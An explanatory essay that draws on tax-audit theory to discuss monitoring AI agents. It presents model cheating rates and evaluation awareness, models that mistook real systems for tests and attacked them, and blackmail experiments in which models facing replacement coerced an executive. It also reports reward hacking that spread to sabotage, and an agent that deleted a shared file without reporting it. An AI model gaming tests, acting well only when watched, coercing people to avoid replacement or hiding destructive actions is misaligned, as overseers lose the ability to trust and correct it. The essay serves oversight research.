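Monitors also have to be switched on, because agents doing unmonitored tasks are like taxpayers with no chance of an audit. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which states that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running on the agents involved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people, concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had applied it.

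### Some models cheat much more than others

Unlike a tax office, which can't choose its taxpayers, a company can choose which model to use and can learn something about a model's type in advance. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and publishes the results for 20 models. The rates below are averaged over 25 scenarios and come from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's report on the tracker. The last column applies the formula above to each rate.

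| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Random reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 4 |

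In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between models are far too large overall to be chance, but small ones may be, because each variant of a scenario ran only five times and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The gap between the two Claude models suggests that a record doesn't carry over from one version to the next either. A tax office can learn about a taxpayer over thirty years, but a company may have only a few months before its agents are in effect different ones.

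A company using the worst model in the table would need only a handful of reviews to discover that it misbehaves, and its best response would be to change models rather than hire more reviewers. Confirming that a model rarely misbehaves takes far more reviews, because people could read its work for weeks without finding anything and still not know whether the true rate was 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000.

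These rates depend on the situation as well as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts under ordinary instructions, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Yet four of the models cheated more when told not to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A company should therefore use published rates as a rough ranking of models, and measure the rate in its own work before relying on it.

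A cheating rate also doesn't show whether a model is an opportunist. The agent that deleted the file may not have weighed the risk of being caught.

### Why a good test record can mislead

A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, like an opportunist in a trial period.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real, recognises 90% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%. A company that relied on this figure would expect the model to misbehave in 50 of every 10,000 real tasks, when it would actually misbehave in 500.

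Some evidence suggests that models are recognising tests more often. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

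The same difficulty arises with GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, at 0.8%. According to OpenAI's system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous model (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). The 0.8% could still be accurate, especially as Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure would be for a model that couldn't recognise tests.

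Counting how often a model mentions a test will miss some cases of evaluation awareness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where its internal activity indicated that it had recognised an evaluation that its text didn't mention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

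Training can have a similar effect. A paper summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* found that models got better safety scores on benchmarks after training on text describing how evaluations work. Opportunistic taxpayers gain the same advantage if they learn how a risk score works, but they have to look for that information. A model may learn how evaluations work from its training data without anyone intending it.

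Random review of real work avoids much of this problem. People can choose which tasks to review after the model has finished them, so the model cannot distinguish those tasks from the rest. In the example above, 50 random reviews of real work would have a 92% chance of finding at least one bad task, while 50 tests would have a 22% chance. But the bad tasks found by review have already been done for real, so this is a poor way to learn about dangerous actions.

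### Models that took reality for a test

Models do not always behave better when they think they are in a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

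*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) had already attributed the incidents known by August partly to motivated reasoning, which here seems to have meant that the models accepted whatever view of the situation let them continue the task.

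A model that thinks nothing is at stake in a test may do things it wouldn't do in earnest, and so look more dangerous than it is. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that a model on its best behaviour in a test looks safer than it is. A bad test result would then be hard to interpret too. The real harm arises when the model is wrong about whether it is being tested.

However, AISI's replays suggest that a mistaken belief in a simulation doesn't fully explain the attacks. When told that its target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. It may not have accepted what it was told, or it may have given the task more weight than the harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety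 tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's technology also took unauthorised actions online, so the problem isn't limited to one developer.

The incidents have limited bearing on everyday work. In the Anthropic and AISI tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had instructions to attack something, whereas a coding assistant that fixes a website runs with its safeguards and has no such instructions.

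### No fines, but other remedies

A tax office deters opportunists with fines. A model has no money, so the nearest equivalent is a negative reward in training, which adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. As with tax evasion, if breaking the rule still brings more reward on average than following it, training favours breaking it. But a fine leaves the evader as opportunistic as before, while a reward or penalty in training changes the model's disposition, and not necessarily in the direction the developer wants.

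Tax offices have no real equivalent to retraining, which lets a developer change every copy of a model at once. An office that discovers a common misunderstanding has to write to every taxpayer who might share it, and some won't read the letter. But Baum warns that retraining may not be enough, because an agent that can tell safety training from training on ordinary tasks may learn to respect the rules only during safety training. People therefore need to review the retrained model's ordinary work afresh, since reviews of the old version don't apply to it.

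Developers can also put a model through the same situation hundreds of times and change a single detail, as AISI did when it specified that the target was real. Researchers who study audits have to compare different taxpayers, because they cannot observe the same person in the same year both with and without an audit.

Replay is particularly useful for detecting rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model finds someone else's password in one task in 3,000 and misbehaves in 30% of those cases. It then misbehaves in 1 task in 10,000 overall, and 50 random reviews would almost certainly find nothing. Ten replays of the password situation would expose the problem with 97% probability. It is hard to know which situation to replay, but a near miss in real work is probably the best clue. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions research in which replaying real conversations gave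 a more accurate measure of misbehaviour, perhaps because real conversations look less like tests.

Replay requires access to the model, which investigators don't always have. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. According to Henry, METR's investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

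Finally, people can read a model's internal activity, whereas a tax examiner has to guess at intent from paperwork and manner. In the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, one component turns internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activity, but some of its sentences may still be false. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a simpler tool that can monitor an agent as it works for one internal signal that accompanies cheating.

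Such tools could help distinguish deliberate violations from honest mistakes, which has been a problem throughout tax research. They are also becoming more necessary. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may see less of how it reached a decision.

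## Could scrutiny make an AI system less cooperative?

Scrutiny could make an AI system less cooperative, but there is little sign so far that it does. When experimenters told models that people were watching or distrusted them, the models' wording and reasoning changed more clearly than the quality of their work. Changes to a model's training have had much larger effects, but the experiments that tested them varied what the training instructions allowed or what the training text said about AI, not how closely people checked the model.

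Scrutiny could make an AI system less cooperative if the model usually does more than anyone checks for, but does less of this extra work after a sign of distrust. Suppose a coding agent assigned to fix one bug usually mentions two others that it comes across. If it stops mentioning them when its instructions warn of an audit, the developer loses useful information, whether or not the model has anything like hurt feelings. This is conceivable because language models learn from human writing, which describes many employees who do the bare minimum for a suspicious boss.

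The distrust also has to reach the model, which could happen through its instructions, the way developers train it, or the text it learns from. Secret review of finished work doesn't reach the model in any of these ways, so it can't make the model less cooperative unless the findings later enter its instructions or training.

### Distrust in the instructions

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, had four models manage a company's email. The messages revealed that the company planned to replace the model and that its chief executive was having an affair, which gave the model a motive and the means for blackmail. One version of the instructions added neutral facts about the company. Another said that colleagues trusted the model and valued its judgement, and a third said that staff doubted its reliability and that a review would decide its future.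 Hryszko ran each model 200 times with each version. The table shows how often each model resorted to blackmail or other coercion.

| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trusting words halved coercion by Gemini, but distrustful words made no clear difference compared with neutral ones. Given the margin of error, distrustful words could have raised coercion by about 6 percentage points at most. The other models coerced too rarely for the experiment to show an effect.

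Whether Gemini's result counts as a hidden cost of control depends on the comparison. Falk and Kosfeld compared principals who imposed a minimum with principals who could have imposed one but chose not to, which is closer to comparing the distrustful version with the trusting one. Gemini coerced people about twice as often when distrusted as when trusted. But on these figures, a company that added a warning to neutral instructions would see no increase in coercion.

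The wording also changed what the models wrote in their private reasoning, even when it didn't change what they did. Distrustful wording raised the share of GPT-4o's reasoning that mentioned self-preservation from 54% to 78%. Trusting wording reduced deceptive content in Claude's reasoning from 15% to 1%. This could matter if such reasoning sometimes leads to action. However, all four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

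Blackmail is very different from holding back voluntary effort, as people do under control. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) comes closer to measuring voluntary effort by counting the faults that a coding agent found without being told about them. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through nine debugging tasks five times under each of three sets of instructions. It found an average of 38.6 such faults per run with ordinary instructions, 42.4 when threatened with replacement, and 48.2 with instructions that expressed trust.

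The threats therefore did not measurably reduce voluntary effort. The gain from trust is hard to attribute to trust, because those instructions also contained a five-step debugging method. WUJI, who created and promotes the instructions, also had an interest in the result. An earlier comparison in the same paper is even less reliable, because its table lists 51 unmentioned faults for the trusted agent but only 33 faults in total.

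Threats don't seem to affect accuracy much either. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threatening or tipping models had no meaningful effect on their scores in difficult academic tests. The prompts included a threat to punch the model and the promise of a trillion-dollar tip, according to Search Engine Journal. However, a test question with one right answer leaves little room for a model to do more than it has to, so this experiment could easily have missed a drop in cooperation.

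Two other studies announced monitoring without threatening replacement. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. When the instructions said that people were monitoring the debate, the variety of the models' vocabulary grew by about 25% between the first round and the last. It grew by 22% when the monitor was supposedly another AI system, and by 18% when researchers were only an audience. This shows that models respond to being told about an observer, but a wider vocabulary doesn't indicate a change in effort.

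*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) examines whether models admit in their written reasoning what influenced their answers. Telling models that someone was watching their reasoning raised the admission rate by only 1.1 percentage points, which may be due to chance. Warning them that responses hiding an influence would be flagged raised it by 6 points, so the stricter message, if anything, made the models more open.

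### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to put a model in the agent's role in Falk and Kosfeld's game. The nearest is a 2025 experiment, summarised in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), in which AI principals chose between contracts based on incentives, trust or bonuses, and AI agents chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to trust, but this preference does not show whether being controlled makes an agent give less.

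Researchers have also had models play the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the game to measure how much models repay trust. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that older models repaid trust significantly differently from people when the game was repeated. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), attempts to build trust mostly worked on Gemini but barely changed how much GPT and DeepSeek invested. The way people or other models react to control may therefore be a poor guide to how a given model will react.

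A direct test would need a task in which the agent has to give something up to help the principal. Suppose an agent can take 120 actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and has to divide them between two users. One user, the principal, wants it to look for faults in some software. The principal can either require at least 5 actions or set no minimum, and the agent knows the principal had both options. Experimenters would compare how many actions the agent gave the principal in each case, and how many faults it found.

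The agent might take the minimum as a hint that 5 actions are enough, and give less for that reason alone. To separate this from a reaction to distrust, experimenters could set no minimum for another group of agents but have a third party mention that 5 actions usually suffice. To test whether being singled out matters, they could apply the minimum to every agent in one group, to agents picked by lottery in a second, and to agents picked by a risk score in a third.

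If free agents gave the principal 40 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 20, about 250 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 actions. Recruiting that many pairs of people for every group would be expensive, but experimenters can replay the task with a model.

### Training that treats a model as an opponent

The instructions a model receives during training can affect its later conduct more than those it receives once deployed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, a form of reward hacking. According to Hryszko's summary, these models then misbehaved much more widely, for example by sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training left up to 70% of this misconduct. Adding a line to the training instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced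 the misconduct by 75–90%.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Suppose a model is told to write a working program that passes ten tests, and it writes one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Rewarding the model then reinforces breaking the rules. If the instructions had said that only passing the tests mattered, the same reward would reinforce following instructions, which should cause less harm when the model moves on to other work.

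*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) similarly found in four settings that asking for bad behaviour during training made models less likely to learn it, without much loss of useful skills. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread of misconduct from reward hacking and its reduction by inoculation prompting. Training on tasks that were harder to cheat on also reduced this spread.

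None of these experiments compared a trusting training regime with a hostile one, or changed how often people checked the model. They do suggest that strict rules are risky when they are poorly enforced. If the instructions forbid cheating but the checks catch only one cheat in ten, training rewards the model for disobeying the other nine times. The developer could stop rewarding disobedience by improving the checks or dropping the rule, but only better checks would also stop the cheating. On this evidence, training can go wrong because of too little effective scrutiny as well as badly worded instructions.

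Reframing may also hide misconduct instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well in standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. A prompt with a similar form could trigger this even if it had the opposite meaning. Training models on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These conditions are probably closer to how Anthropic uses the technique.

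A warning against cheating could therefore make an AI system behave worse because it resembles an old training instruction, without the system reacting to distrust. Someone who saw only the worse behaviour could easily mistake it for a hidden cost of control.

Hryszko proposes a more direct link between adversarial training and bad conduct. Developers train models to please users but also to refuse attacks disguised as innocent requests, so a model may learn to treat the same person as both a source of reward and a threat. The email experiment can't test this idea because it changed the instructions but not the training.

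### Learning from stories about bad AI

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions are self-fulfilling. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. Extra synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

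The models then answered questions that each offered an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as making a successor loyal to themselves. The table shows how often they chose the harmful action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
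| Extra accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Accounts of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that the documents hadn't covered. The extra accounts of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect. Since each question had two options, a model choosing at random would have picked the harmful one half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may both come from models with no settled tendency.

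The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After the later training, the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaviour also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary-text model, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already recognises.

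The documents described what AI systems did, not how people inspected them, so the experiment doesn't show that writing about audits makes models worse. It gives developers little reason to stop publishing reports of misconduct, and some reason to add accounts of systems that behaved well. But in *Shallow Beliefs*, training on synthetic documents failed to stop reward hacking from spreading into other misconduct, even though tests suggested that the model had absorbed their content.

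### What Anthropic and Microsoft propose

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. It says that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It also explains the reasons for Anthropic's wishes, because the company thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. The inoculation experiments make that plausible, since they show that an explanation can change what a model learns from the same act, but they tested short instructions rather than a long statement of values.

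Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

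Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, makes a case for control that doesn't accuse the models of anything. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* argues that companies should treat models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's influence even if they mean well. Software outside the model should therefore limit what the model can do and keep a record that it can't alter. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

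These positions can be combined. A company can explain its reasons to a model in training and still restrict the model's access to customer records. Nadella's reason for control also resembles the one that people accepted most readily in Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment, where the minimum might apply to a computer and so implied little about the agent. It is unknown whether such a reason makes any difference to a model.

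Nadella and Anthropic disagree more about whether good behaviour should earn lighter control. Nadella would assume from the start that a model is compromised. Good character is only a partial defence against compromise, because a well-meaning agent could still follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Anthropic's approach could eventually let people benefit from work that constant restrictions would prevent, but it needs evidence of trustworthiness that a model can't produce just by recognising a test.

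### What a hidden cost would change

If scrutiny doesn't make AI systems less cooperative, sparing trustworthy models only saves reviewers' time and avoids delays. A developer could then choose which models to check without worrying about how the checks affect cooperation. The savings can still be large. If approving an action in advance delays a task by ten minutes, checking 20 dangerous tasks a day causes a little over three hours of delay in total, while checking all 10,000 tasks causes nearly 1,700 hours.

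If scrutiny does make an AI system less cooperative, its wording and visibility may matter as much as its amount. A tax office can seldom examine a café's accounts without the owner finding out, but a developer can read an agent's finished work without giving the agent any sign of it. The developer also has no obvious reason to tell an agent that it has a high risk score. Blocked actions and waits for approval are harder to hide, so it would be safer to apply them to certain kinds of action, rather than to suspected models, and to describe them in neutral words.

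Complete secrecy would give up the benefit of warnings. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, a warning cut cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%. Assuming a spoiled attempt is as bad as a cheated one, such a warning would do more harm than good only if it spoiled more than a third of the attempts that would have been honest without it. None of the evidence on distrustful wording suggests a loss that large. But since a few models cheated more after the warning, a company should test its instructions with and without a warning on the model it uses.
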